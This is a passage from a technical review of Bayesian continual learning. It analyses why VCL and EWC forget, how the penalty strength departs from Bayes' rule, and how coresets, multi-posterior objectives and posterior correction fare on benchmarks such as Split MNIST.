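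Better density models for network weights may eventually help. Erdogan trained flows that account for a network's symmetries and can both generate weights and evaluate their density. On easy tasks with small networks, the generated weights matched or sometimes beat ordinarily trained ones. On harder tasks, single draws were worse, but averaging predictions over several draws gave comparable accuracy. Erdogan also used a flow trained on one dataset to generate accurate weights for another, but this tested transfer rather than retention.

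Sampling itself has become much more practical since the toy experiment. Sommer and Rügamer collect results for image networks with 11 to 73 million weights, in which sampling matched or beat strong baselines such as ensembles of separately trained networks. They describe storing, compressing and reusing samples as underexplored, and a continual learner would need these steps.

### Exact inference with the wrong model

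Even with an exact posterior, a model can forget an old task if it can't fit all the tasks at once. Kessler and colleagues demonstrate this using exact updates on the model from the first section, in which each observation is an unknown number $\theta$ plus Gaussian noise. Observations from the first task scatter around −1 and those from the second around +1.

After the first task, the estimate is close to −1. After 110 observations from each task it is near 0, so predictions for both tasks are off by about 1. With 20 observations from the first task and 200 from the second, it ends near

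$$\frac{200-20}{220}\approx0.82,$$

which is off by 1.82 for the first task and 0.18 for the second. The model also becomes confident in its answer. After 220 observations, the posterior standard deviation is about 7% of the noise's, although neither task's data centre on the estimate.

Joint training gives the same answers, because the posterior doesn't depend on the order of the data. This loss therefore has a different cause from the loss that a bad approximation produces. Using the earlier notation for accuracy, with $A^{\text{joint}}_1$ for accuracy on task 1 after joint training, the total drop on task 1 over $m$ tasks splits into two parts:

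$$A_{1,1}-A_{m,1}=\underbrace{\big(A_{1,1}-A^{\text{joint}}_1\big)}_{\text{shared with joint training}}+\underbrace{\big(A^{\text{joint}}_1-A_{m,1}\big)}_{\text{specific to sequential training}}.$$

A better posterior can reduce only the second part of the loss, so it would not help in the one-number example, where the whole loss belongs to the first part. In the five toy tasks, joint accuracy was perfect, so all of the loss belongs to the second part. Van de Ven and Tolias got 98.4% from joint training on domain-incremental Split MNIST, so an unsuitable model can explain at most a couple of points of EWC's much larger shortfall there.

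Kessler and colleagues suggest a mixture model for the one-number example because it could represent both means. They add that confirming that a model suits every task requires testing it on data from all of them, which a continual learner doesn't have in advance.

### Unequal amounts of data

Kessler and colleagues extend the argument to neural networks in a lemma about how a single weight changes as observations arrive. They assume that the loss on each data point is quadratic, with the same Hessian for every point, and they linearise the network's output. They also assume that the best weights drift over time. Before each observation, the mean shrinks towards zero by a factor $1-\vartheta$ and the variance gains an amount $\eta^2$. If $\tilde\mu_t$ and $\tilde\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance after this drift, the updates are

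$$\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}=\frac{1}{\tilde\sigma_t^2}+\frac{g_t^2}{s^2},\qquad \mu_t=\sigma_t^2\left(\frac{\tilde\mu_t}{\tilde\sigma_t^2}+\frac{g_t\,y_t}{s^2}\right),$$

where $g_t$ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to the weight and $s^2$ is the noise variance. The formulas closely resemble those for the one-number model. Kessler and colleagues infer that if the current task has more data than the old ones, the data terms will dominate the prior and the network will forget.

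The lemma establishes only the update formulas. The drift assumption causes forgetting even when the tasks are the same size, because old data should count for less if the weights keep changing. With $g_t=1$, $\vartheta=0$ and a drift per step whose standard deviation is one tenth of the noise's, each new observation reduces the influence of all earlier ones by almost 10% once the variance settles. After 110 observations at −1 followed by 110 at +1, the estimate is within 0.0001 of +1, whereas exact updating without drift gives a value near 0.

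Without drift, the imbalance has the same effect as in the one-number example. The larger task gets more weight because it has more data, as it would in joint training on the same datasets. If all tasks should count equally, reweighting the likelihoods would correct this, whereas a more accurate posterior would only reproduce the imbalance more closely.

### The prototype model

From these results Kessler and colleagues argue against sequential inference over network weights and in favour of modelling how the data arise. The practical case for this is reasonable, given how much trouble they had with 10 hidden units. Their alternative, Prototypical Bayesian Continual Learning, restricts Bayesian updating to a small model that allows it in closed form. An ordinary network $f$ turns each image into a vector $z$ (its embedding), and the embeddings of class $y$ follow a Gaussian with covariance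 $\Sigma$ around an unknown centre, the prototype. The model's belief about the prototype is itself a Gaussian with mean $\mu_y$ and precision $\Lambda_y$. After $N_y$ new images of the class, with average embedding $\bar z_y$, the update is

$$\Lambda_y^{\text{new}}=\Lambda_y+N_y\Sigma^{-1},\qquad \Lambda_y^{\text{new}}\mu_y^{\text{new}}=\Lambda_y\mu_y+N_y\Sigma^{-1}\bar z_y.$$

A second set of counts tracks how common each class is. To classify an image, the model picks the class with the highest predictive probability for the image's embedding.

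The updates are exact only if $f$ stays fixed, but gradient descent keeps changing it, so an old prototype describes where $f$ used to map the class's images. To keep the prototypes valid, the method stores 200 examples per task and trains on them along with the new data. The table gives class-incremental accuracy over ten seeds.

| Method | Stores examples | Split MNIST | Split Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
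| VCL | No | 33.0% | 32.8% |
| VCL with a coreset | Yes | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| HIBNN | No | 85.5% | 43.7% |
| FROMP | Yes | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| S-FSVI | Yes | 92.9% | 80.6% |
| Prototype model | Yes | 93.7% | 82.7% |

FROMP and S-FSVI regularise the network's outputs, and HIBNN uses the entropy of its predictions to choose among separate heads. On Split CIFAR-10, the prototype model reached 55.8% accuracy after 384 seconds of training, while S-FSVI reached 50.9% after more than 12 hours.

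The 60-point lead over plain VCL on Split MNIST is weak evidence for the value of exact updating, because VCL stored no examples. In Zhuo and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network that replayed 256 examples per task reached 90.5% on the same benchmark. The setups differ slightly, but stored examples probably account for most of the 93.7%. VCL with a coreset did much worse with the same 200 examples per task, though its standard error on Split MNIST was almost 19 points.

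Freezing the network removes the need to correct old prototypes. *Learning to Continually Learn with the Bayesian Principle* (2024) freezes a network trained in advance. During the task sequence, the network only makes forward passes, which turn each example into a simple Gaussian term, and exact updates combine these terms into a posterior over a small set of variables. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar compromise for a Bayesian network. Its method infers each layer's weights from the data as transformed by the sampled layers before it, so a full update would need the old data again. The method therefore keeps the old weight samples for the earlier layers and updates only the last layer as new data arrive. As a result, the earlier layers learn nothing from later tasks, and predictions for those tasks rely on features inferred from the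 original data.

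## Experiments that change the strength of the penalty

If the stored posterior were accurate, Bayes' rule would fix the strength of the penalty, and any other value would pull training away from the joint solution. But *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* observes that most work has concentrated on how the penalty should differ between weights and has chosen its overall strength by searching over values. The best values found this way are often far from the Bayesian one, which could mean that the posterior is wrong or that something other than Bayesian updating scores better on the benchmark.

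### Generalized VCL

Loo and colleagues gave VCL two adjustable numbers, $\beta$ and $\lambda$, and called the result Generalized VCL. The weight $\beta$ multiplies the KL term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_t}\big[\log p(D_t\mid\theta)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-1}).$$

Setting $\beta=1$ gives ordinary VCL. A smaller value looks like a weaker penalty, but it also changes the Gaussian that the method stores. At the optimum, the precision matrix satisfies

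$$\Sigma_t^{-1}=\Sigma_{t-1}^{-1}+\frac1\beta\,\tilde H_t,\qquad \tilde H_t=\nabla^2_{\mu_t}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q_t}\big[-\log p(D_t\mid\theta)\big],$$

where $\tilde H_t$ is the curvature of the new task's loss, averaged over $q_t$. With $\beta=0.1$, every task adds ten times its averaged curvature to the stored precision. The next task's objective then multiplies the KL term by 0.1, and the two factors cancel. If $\delta$ is the change in the means, the pull on them during task $t+1$ is

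$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\Big(\sum_{s\le t}\tilde H_s+\beta\,\Sigma_0^{-1}\Big)\delta.$$

So lowering $\beta$ weakens the initial prior but doesn't directly change how strongly the old data constrain the weights. With a quadratic loss, lowering $\beta$ has very little effect on the penalty. In the two-weight example, taking $\beta$ to zero would lower the mean-field penalty's precision from 101 to 100.

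For other losses, $\beta$ determines how far from the mean the method measures the curvature, because a smaller $\beta$ makes $q_t$ narrower. For example, if a single weight has an old loss of $\theta^4$ and we ignore the prior, the fitted Gaussian has a variance of $\sqrt{\beta/12}$. The curvature averaged over it is $\sqrt{12\beta}$, which is 3.46 for $\beta=1$ and 0.35 for $\beta=0.01$. If the next task moves the weight to 3, the true loss rises by 81, but the penalty is only 15.6 with $\beta=1$ and 1.6 with $\beta=0.01$. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the Gaussian collapses onto its mean and the averaged curvature becomes the Hessian at that point, which is zero here. In this limit, the method recovers online EWC with $\lambda=1$, provided the tasks are the same size and the Fisher information replaces the Hessian. With Kronecker-factored Gaussians, the same limit gives the method of Ritter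 and colleagues.

Loo and colleagues checked this behaviour on one-weight models with $\beta$ at 0.1, 1 and 10. One loss was steep near its minimum, flatter further out and then steep again, and the estimated curvature was high at $\beta=0.1$, low at 1 and high at 10. They used two other losses to show how $\beta=1$ can fail. The penalty is too weak if the loss is flat near its minimum and steep further away, and too strong if the loss has a sharp dip and then levels off. In both cases a smaller $\beta$ makes the error worse, yet the values that worked best on real benchmarks were 0.05 to 0.2. The one-weight models therefore show that $\beta$ matters, but not why values below 1 should help.

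The derivation fixes $\lambda$ at 1, so to match the way people use EWC, Loo and colleagues had to add a separate multiplier. They first raised both Gaussians inside the KL term to the power $\lambda$. This multiplies the pull on the means by $\lambda$ and leaves the terms that fit the variances unchanged. It also strengthened the pull towards the initial prior, which hurt performance, so the final method applies $\lambda$ only to the precision that came from data:

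$$\tilde\Sigma_{t-1}^{-1}=\lambda\big(\Sigma_{t-1}^{-1}-\Sigma_0^{-1}\big)+\Sigma_0^{-1}.$$

This objective penalizes changes to the means as strongly as if there had been $\lambda$ times as much old data, but it fits the variances using the actual amount, so no Gaussian prior corresponds to it.

Loo and colleagues connect both $\lambda$ and $\beta$ to cold posteriors. A cold posterior is a posterior raised to a power above 1, which makes it narrower. Bayesian neural networks trained on a single dataset often predict better with one. Loo and colleagues interpret $\lambda$ as regularising towards a cold version of the old posterior. The link to $\beta$ is looser. If $q_t$ could be any distribution, a $\beta$ of 0.1 would raise each task's likelihood to the tenth power and leave the prior unchanged, whereas a cold posterior raises both. Unlike $\lambda$, $\beta$ would not favour old tasks over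 new ones, because every task's likelihood would be raised to the same power.

### Gains over ordinary VCL

The experiments used five multi-head benchmarks. Easy-CHASY and Hard-CHASY each have ten tasks of recognising handwritten LaTeX symbols, with only 16 training images per class. The Split MNIST sequence also includes five tasks of Japanese characters. Split CIFAR starts with all of CIFAR-10, then has five ten-class tasks from CIFAR-100. The mixed sequence uses eight image datasets in random order. The table gives final average accuracy over five runs and the settings found by grid search for Generalized VCL.

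| Benchmark | Plain training | VCL | Generalized VCL | Online EWC | $\beta$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-CHASY | 75.3% | 78.4% | 88.9% | 73.4% | 0.05 | 100 |
| Hard-CHASY | 47.1% | 45.8% | 64.4% | 56.4% | 0.05 | 100 |
| Split MNIST, 10 tasks | 76.2% | 92.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Split CIFAR | 74.7% | 44.2% | 70.6% | 77.1% | 0.2 | 1,000 |
| Mixed datasets | 35.4% | 26.9% | 49.0% | 62.8% | 0.1 | 100 |

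The gains over VCL range from 2 to 26 points. Only the Split MNIST gain, which is 2.2 points or about three and a half standard errors, comes from $\beta$ alone, because the search left $\lambda$ at 1. On the other four benchmarks, the search changed both $\beta$ and $\lambda$, while VCL had nothing to tune.

Reduced forgetting accounts for nearly all of the gain on the mixed datasets and about four fifths of it on Split CIFAR. On Easy-CHASY it accounts for only 3.3 of the 10.5 points. The rest comes from learning each task better initially, and tempering also helps networks trained on one dataset in this way.

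Online EWC is a limiting case of Generalized VCL, so Generalized VCL with the right settings should never do worse. But it scored 6.5 points lower on Split CIFAR, where it was also below plain training, and almost 14 points lower on the mixed datasets. Loo and colleagues blame the optimisation. On a logistic regression with three parameters, training took 17 minutes to converge with $\beta=0.0001$ and 1.7 minutes with $\beta=1$, and shorter runs ended at completely different weights. The best settings in the table may therefore be only the best that training could reach, which would make them weak evidence of which curvature best describes the old loss.

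Smaller values of $\beta$ also reduce pruning. Loo and colleagues found that VCL often switches off a unit by giving its bias a negative mean and a small variance. The small variance makes the bias hard to change, so later tasks can't turn the unit back on, and a larger $\lambda$ makes this worse. To test this explanation, they gave each task its own scale and shift for every unit, so that a task could switch a unit off without changing the shared weights. This raised VCL's accuracy by an average of 12.7 points over the five benchmarks, but online EWC's by only 2.2. Task-specific parameters make any method more flexible, so the difference between the two gains is better evidence that pruning was harming VCL than VCL's gain alone. The result counts against Swaroop and colleagues' suggestion that pruning helps by saving units for later tasks. It also suggests that a smaller $\beta$ can improve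 accuracy by reducing pruning, even without a better curvature estimate.

### Adding an EWC penalty to VCL

Batra and Clark (2024), in *EVCL*, left VCL's KL term in place and added a second penalty on top. For each weight, with Fisher information $F_i$ from the previous task, the extra term is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\Big[(\mu_{t,i}-\mu_{t-1,i})^2+(\sigma_{t,i}^2-\sigma_{t-1,i}^2)^2\Big],\qquad \lambda=100.$$

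The variance term can have little effect. For a weight with a standard deviation of 0.01, doubling the variance contributes a ten-thousandth as much as moving the mean by one standard deviation. The method is in effect VCL with a stronger penalty on changes to the means.

With an accurate posterior, the KL term would already contain the old data's curvature, and the new term would count that data again. The size of the overcount depends on the scale of the Fisher information. If it is on the same scale as the KL term, a weight constrained only by the previous task behaves as though that task had 101 times its actual data. If the Fisher information is averaged per image while the KL term covers all 12,000 images of a Split MNIST task, the new term adds less than 1% to the penalty.

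| Benchmark, 5 tasks each | VCL | VCL plus EWC penalty | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 91.5% | 93.5% | 65% |
| Split MNIST | 94% | 98.4% | 88% |
| Split notMNIST | 89.7% | 91.7% | 62.9% |
| Split Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 96.2% | 74% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 72% | 74% | 59% |

Batra and Clark argue that adding the Fisher information keeps the approximation closer to the true posterior. But it counts the same data twice, which can't help in that way if the KL penalty already gave the data the right weight. The gains of 2 to 6 points therefore suggest that the KL penalty was too weak. Unfinished training is one likely reason, because the variances may still have been too large after 100 passes per task, and variances that are too large weaken the penalty. The Fisher information depends on the means but not on the fitted variances, so it can partly compensate. On Split MNIST, Swaroop and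 colleagues reached 98.5% with VCL alone by training it better, about the same as the combined method's 98.4%.

The baselines leave room for other explanations. VCL's 94% on Split MNIST is below the 97.0% in the original VCL paper. The EWC baseline used the same $\lambda$ of 100 as the combined method, and its 88% is about what van de Ven and Tolias got with plain training. The figures are averages of three runs. A useful control would be VCL with a tuned multiplier on its own penalty for moving the means, as in Generalized VCL, where the tuned $\lambda$ was 100 on three of five benchmarks. Without that control, we can't tell whether the Fisher information itself helps or whether any stronger penalty would do the same.

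*Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) varied EWC's $\lambda$ over ten tasks, with and without replay of stored examples. Without replay, a $\lambda$ of 1,000 worked best, and 100 allowed clearly more forgetting than larger values. With replay, EWC added only a marginal benefit, and a $\lambda$ of 100,000 made the results worse. We would expect this if the old data were being counted twice, although replay could make almost any penalty redundant.

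### When the posterior becomes too narrow

Too strong a penalty causes the opposite failure, which *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* calls catastrophic remembering: the network keeps its old knowledge but can't learn anything new. Precision accumulates even at the Bayesian strength. Suppose each task has a quadratic loss in a single weight, with curvature $h$ and its minimum at $m_t$. Starting from a prior precision $\Lambda_0$, exact updating gives

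$$\Lambda_t=\Lambda_0+t\,h,\qquad \mu_t=\mu_{t-1}+\frac{h}{\Lambda_0+t\,h}\,(m_t-\mu_{t-1}).$$

With a weak prior, the tenth task moves the weight a tenth of the way to its own minimum. This is correct, because the weight ends at the average of all ten minima, as in joint training. Ritter and colleagues multiply each new task's curvature by $\lambda$ when adding it to the penalty. Task $t$ then moves the weight a fraction $1/(1+\lambda(t-1))$ of the way to its minimum, so with $\lambda=100$ even the second task moves it only 1/101 of the way.

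Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *NORACL*, work out how fast learning declines when a network of fixed size uses EWC. Each task in their model is to associate one random input with a target. A layer of $M$ random, untrained units turns the input into a feature vector $x$ of length about 1, and only the output weights $w$ learn. Each input adds an average of $1/M$ to every weight's Fisher information, so after $t$ inputs the penalty on each weight has strength $t/M$. Minimising the squared error plus this penalty gives

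$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{(y-w^\top x)\,x}{1+t/M}.$$

The prediction for the new input moves a fraction $M/(M+t)$ of the way to its target $y$. With 100 units, the fraction is 91% after 10 tasks, 50% after 100 and 9% after 1,000. Raghunathan and colleagues describe this as a decline proportional to $1/t$, which holds once $t$ is much larger than $M$.

The formula combines the effects of an approximation error and a limit on capacity. While there are fewer tasks than units, a new feature vector almost always points partly in a direction that the old ones left free. An exact posterior with a weak prior would use that direction to learn the new target almost fully without disturbing the old ones. The diagonal penalty doesn't represent these free directions and constrains every weight a little more with each task, so after 50 tasks the network already learns only 67% of a new target. When the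 tasks far outnumber the units, the old data constrain all directions about equally. The exact precision matrix is then close to the diagonal one, so exact updating slows down in the same way. A more accurate posterior could not prevent that part of the decline. Raghunathan and colleagues avoid it by adding units during training, which have zero Fisher information and are therefore free to learn.

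They also tested real networks on 50 permuted MNIST tasks with a single head and estimated the number of weights still free to change as $\sum_i 1/(1+\lambda\tilde F_i)$, where $\tilde F_i$ is the stored Fisher information. The estimate fell in every network, fastest in one with two layers of 32 units. The growing network finished with the highest accuracy, about 48%, ahead of a fixed network of roughly its final size.

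However, the experiment doesn't test the derivation directly, because the derivation sums the Fisher information over tasks and the experiment used a moving average, $\tilde F\leftarrow0.9\tilde F+0.1F$. If the tasks are alike, this average reaches 65% of its limit after ten tasks and then levels off. Each task's contribution also shrinks to 12% of its initial size after 20 more tasks, so part of the low final accuracy is probably ordinary forgetting.

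Network size matters most when the network is small and the tasks share little. On ten permuted MNIST tasks, the accuracy of fixed two-layer networks rose from 41.9% to 73.3% as the number of parameters roughly quadrupled. On Split CIFAR-10 with features from a frozen network, increasing the number of parameters from 82,000 to 1.5 million changed accuracy by less than a percentage point.

### Discounting old evidence on purpose

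Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty (MESU), the method in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, keeps the posterior from narrowing indefinitely by aiming at a different target: the posterior given only the last $N$ batches of data. Moving that window forward should mean multiplying in the new batch's likelihood and dividing out the oldest one's, but the oldest batch is gone. MESU in effect assumes that every batch in the window contributed equally, and removes an equal share of what the stored distribution has learned:

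$$q_t(\theta)\;\approx\;\mathrm{proj}\Big(p(D_t\mid\theta)\;q_{t-1}(\theta)^{1-1/N}\;p(\theta)^{1/N}\Big).$$

For a mean-field Gaussian and a large $N$, this leads to simple updates. Let $C$ be the expected loss on the current batch, and let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ be the prior's mean and variance. Each weight then changes by

$$\Delta\mu=-\sigma^2\frac{\partial C}{\partial\mu}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N\sigma_0^2}(\mu_0-\mu),\qquad
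\Delta\sigma=-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\frac{\partial C}{\partial\sigma}+\frac{\sigma}{2N\sigma_0^2}(\sigma_0^2-\sigma^2).$$

The variance acts as a learning rate, so uncertain weights change more. The terms containing $N$ slowly return both the mean and the standard deviation to their prior values unless new data counteract this.

The link to the Hessian comes from asking where the variance settles. If the loss has curvature $h$ in this weight, then $\partial C/\partial\sigma=h\sigma$, and setting $\Delta\sigma=0$ gives

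$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}+N\,h.$$

The variance therefore approaches $1/(N H_{ii})$, where $H_{ii}$ is the Hessian's diagonal entry for the weight. Without the forgetting terms, $t$ replaces $N$, so the variance shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, and the learning rate shrinks with it until the weight hardly moves.

C2N, the Paris-Saclay laboratory where several of MESU's developers work, reports that MESU outperforms widely used methods based on memory consolidation or task boundaries. Joint training on every task is not the right reference for a method that drops old data by design, and choosing $N$ means deciding how long old data should count. Some versions of online EWC also limit the influence of old data. Schwarz and colleagues applied a factor of 0.95 to old curvature, which caps the total at about 20 tasks' worth. Loo and colleagues also tried such a factor and saw no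 improvement, but none of their sequences had more than ten tasks, so there was less accumulated precision to reduce.

### Why the best strength departs from Bayes' rule

Some of the departure from Bayes' rule may come from the benchmarks' use of average accuracy, which weights every task equally, whereas Bayes' rule weights every example equally. Unequal dataset sizes can also raise $\lambda$ without any departure from the rule. In Split CIFAR, the first task has 50,000 training images and each later one has 5,000. If the loss and the Fisher information are both averages over examples, Bayes' rule gives $\lambda = 10$ for the second task. Online EWC's best value on that benchmark was 100, and the difference in dataset size may explain up to a factor of ten.

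The benefit of cold posteriors is harder to attribute to a poor approximation, because they often improve predictions even when the posterior comes from Markov chain sampling. Cold posteriors could explain why a $\beta$ below 1 helps, especially where the gain comes from learning each task better. But they strengthen the influence of all the data equally, so they don't explain why old tasks should count 100 times as much as new ones.

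An inaccurate posterior is the more convincing explanation for large values of $\lambda$. The best evidence is joint training, which uses the old tasks' exact loss with no extra multiplier. It beat online EWC on all five of Loo and colleagues' benchmarks, although EWC's multipliers ranged from 5 to 10,000. For example, it scored 80.9% against 77.1% on Split CIFAR and 84.3% against 62.8% on the mixed datasets. If weighting old tasks a hundred times more heavily improved results on these benchmarks, joint training should have been at a disadvantage. This fits the view of Ritter and colleagues that the best $\lambda$ depends on how closely the stored Gaussian matches the true posterior, and their own best value with Kronecker factors was only 3.

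If a large $\lambda$ makes up for a poor approximation, a better curvature estimate should work best with a smaller one. *Unbiased Online Curvature Approximation for Regularized Graph Continual Learning* (2025) offers some support. Its method updates the curvature during training instead of storing an old estimate, and it worked best with a $\lambda$ of 0.1 on three graph datasets, whereas EWC typically needs a large value. However, the search covered only 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, which leaves out the Bayesian value of 1, and a difference in the scale of the curvature could also explain the small value. A cleaner test would use a model small enough to compare increasingly accurate approximations, up to the exact old loss, put them all on the same scale, and record whether the best $\lambda$ moves towards 1 as the error shrinks.

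## Methods that correct or bypass posterior errors

Changing the strength of the penalty doesn't make the stored posterior more accurate, but other methods try to repair the posterior or avoid passing it from task to task. These methods can also serve as experiments, because if removing an error reduces forgetting, the error was causing some of it. The results are hard to interpret, though, because most repairs also train the network on old data again, which reduces forgetting whether or not errors in the posterior caused it.

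### Coresets

In the coreset version of VCL, Nguyen and colleagues set aside a few examples from each task and keep them out of the stored posterior. If $C_t$ is the coreset after task $t$, the method makes two projections:

$$\tilde q_t=\mathrm{proj}\big(\tilde q_{t-1}(\theta)\,p(D_t\cup C_{t-1}\setminus C_t\mid\theta)\big),\qquad q_t=\mathrm{proj}\big(\tilde q_t(\theta)\,p(C_t\mid\theta)\big).$$

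The approximate posterior $\tilde q_t$ incorporates all data outside the coreset, including any examples that have just left it. Updating $\tilde q_t$ on the coreset gives $q_t$, which the network uses for prediction. The next task starts from $\tilde q_t$, so each example counts only once, but the coreset's corrections are not carried forward.

A coreset of 200 examples per task raised accuracy on Permuted MNIST from 90% to 93%, whether the examples were chosen at random or to be spread out. With 5,000 examples per task, accuracy reached 95.5%. Forty examples per task raised accuracy from 97.0% to about 98.4% on Split MNIST and from 92% to 96% on Split notMNIST. Training on the coreset alone did poorly on Permuted MNIST, so the stored posterior also helped there. On single-head Split MNIST, however, Farquhar and Gal found that the posterior gave no improvement over using 40 images per task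 alone.

A coreset of 200 images, 0.3% of a task's training data, closed three of the seven percentage points between VCL and joint training. A coreset helps much less in the two-weight example, where the data give $\theta_1+\theta_2=2$ for task 1 and $\theta_1=3$ for task 2. Holding back a tenth of task 1's data moves the final prediction for task 1 only from 2.99 to 2.89, while exact updating gives 2.01. The shape of the loss probably explains the difference. When a network starts getting an old image wrong, the true loss on that image can be ten times what a quadratic penalty predicts, so a few stored images can supply much of the missing penalty. Another possible reason is that VCL's training was unfinished, since Swaroop and colleagues trained for longer without a coreset and reached 93%, the same accuracy as with one.

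### Regularising towards several past posteriors

Temporal-difference VCL, which Melo and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, aims at the accumulation of errors directly. VCL builds $q_t$ from $q_{t-1}$ and the new data. One could also start $k$ tasks back, from $q_{t-k}$, and use the data from all $k$ tasks since then:

$$T_k=\mathbb E_{\theta\sim q_t}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\log p(D_{t-i}\mid\theta)\Big]-\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-k}).$$

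$T_1$ is ordinary VCL. Averaging $T_1$ to $T_n$ gives the $n$-step objective:

$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim q_t}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{n-i}{n}\log p(D_{t-i}\mid\theta)\Big]-\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-i-1}).$$

The data from task $t-i$ get a weight of $(n-i)/n$ because they appear only in the objectives that start before that task. The second version replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which recent posteriors count for more:

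$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}w_k\,T_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{(1-\lambda)\,\lambda^{k-1}}{1-\lambda^n}.$$

(This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the penalty strength.) The KL penalty toward $q_{t-k}$ then has weight $w_k$, and the data from task $t-i$ have total weight $(\lambda^i-\lambda^n)/(1-\lambda^n)$.

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives VCL, and as $\lambda$ approaches 1 the weights become equal. The method's name comes from temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning technique that also builds new estimates from several earlier ones.

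The error recursion shows what averaging does. If the old data are available in full, the $n$-step objective replaces $e_t=e_{t-1}+r_t$ with

$$e_t=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}e_{t-k}+r_t+\text{constant}.$$

A bad projection therefore enters the next posterior at only $1/n$ of its strength. Later posteriors also inherit the error indirectly, through earlier posteriors that contain part of it, and in a long sequence its contribution settles at $2/(n+1)$. With $n=2$, the contribution goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.63, and settles at two thirds. With $n=8$, it settles at 0.22. Errors in a consistent direction still grow in proportion to the number of tasks, but more slowly than in VCL.

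Melo and colleagues describe both objectives as equivalent to VCL's. Their proof replaces $q_{t-1}$ with the normalised product of $q_{t-2}$ and the likelihood of task $t-1$. These two distributions are equal only if the projection at task $t-1$ was exact, in which case there is no error to dilute. Any advantage over VCL therefore comes from cases where the objectives are not equivalent.

The two-weight example shows how much the objectives can differ and how much of the benefit comes from the old data. For $n=2$, the objective weights task 1's data by one half and splits the KL penalty between the mean-field posterior and the original prior.

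| Objective for task 2 | Prediction for task 1 (observed 2) | Prediction for task 2 (observed 3) |
|---|---|---|
| VCL | 2.99 | 1.99 |
| Two-step objective | 2.56 | 2.13 |
| Two-step penalties, no old data | 3.30 | 2.32 |
| VCL plus task 1's data at half weight | 2.57 | 1.85 |
| Original prior plus both tasks' data | 2.01 | 2.96 |

Without old data, the extra penalty makes forgetting worse, because the earlier distribution contains no information about task 1. Adding the same old data to ordinary VCL gives almost the same improvement on task 1. The second penalty helps with task 2, because VCL plus replay counts half of task 1's data twice and the two-step objective doesn't. When all the old data is available, dropping the stored posterior works best.

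### Results and missing controls

Melo and colleagues tested the method on several task sequences with limited replay. PermutedMNIST-Hard has ten tasks and allows 200 stored examples from each of the two most recent tasks. Its network has a single head and two layers of 100 units. CIFAR100-10 and TinyImageNet-10 use a larger convolutional network with a separate head for each task. The table gives average accuracy after all ten tasks.

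| Method | PermutedMNIST-Hard | CIFAR100-10 | TinyImageNet-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Plain training with replay | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| VCL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| VCL with a coreset | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| $n$-step objective | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| $\lambda$-weighted objective | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The gains on PermutedMNIST-Hard are well above the variation between seeds, and they come from better retention of earlier tasks. After ten tasks, accuracy on the first task was about 50% for VCL, 60% for VCL with a coreset, and 80% to 85% for the new objectives.

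However, the VCL baseline looks weak. Plain VCL stores no examples, so the replay limits don't affect it, and the task is the same as in the original Permuted MNIST experiment, where Nguyen and colleagues got 90% with a network of the same size. That is slightly more than the new method's 89%. One possible cause is that Melo and colleagues stopped training after five passes without improvement, which may be too soon for a method that improves as slowly as VCL. The new objective also helped two other variational methods, raising one from 0.73 to 0.84 and the other from 0.83 to 0.88, though the gain was smallest for the strongest baseline.

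The experiments don't cleanly separate the effect of using several posteriors from that of replay, though two baselines come close. Plain training with replay has the old data but no posterior, and its result of 0.51 shows that a posterior is needed when replay is this limited. Coreset VCL has both old data and a posterior, but it uses the stored examples only just before prediction, so they never improve the posterior passed to the next task. The experiments lack a control that runs VCL with a single past posterior and the same old examples in its main objective, as in the fourth row of the two-weight table.

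The published ablations vary only $n$, $\lambda$ and the multiplier on the KL term. Accuracy on PermutedMNIST-Hard improved up to $n=5$, then levelled off or fell slightly. The memory covers only two old tasks, so raising $n$ above 3 adds no new examples. Any improvement from $n=3$ to $n=5$ is therefore the best evidence that the additional posteriors help, but the same change also raises the weights on the replayed tasks from 2/3 and 1/3 to 4/5 and 3/5.

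Because replay is limited, the tested objective also differs from the derived one. With $n=5$, two of the five terms require data from tasks no longer in memory. The $\lambda$-weighted version used $n=8$ and $\lambda=0.5$, which puts 88% of the weight on terms that need at most two old tasks, but only 200 of 60,000 examples are available even for those terms. On TinyImageNet-10, the tuned multiplier on the KL term was $10^{-9}$. A penalty that small could matter only if the fitted variances were also very small, so most of the gain there may be due to replay.

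Keeping several posteriors also takes memory. For the small Permuted MNIST network, eight mean-field posteriors contain about 1.4 million numbers, the same as 1,800 MNIST images, or 200 from each of nine old tasks. In a preliminary test by Melo and colleagues, an ordinary network that replayed that many images stayed accurate. The method makes more sense where privacy or other rules limit how many examples a learner may keep.

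### Posterior correction

Khan derives the exact term that is missing from VCL's objective. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on old example $i$, let $\ell_0$ be the negative log prior, and let $q_t$ be the best Gaussian for the first $t$ examples together. At that optimum, $q_t$ factorises into one surrogate per loss:

$$q_t(\theta)\propto\prod_{i=0}^{t}e^{-\hat\ell_i(\theta)},\qquad
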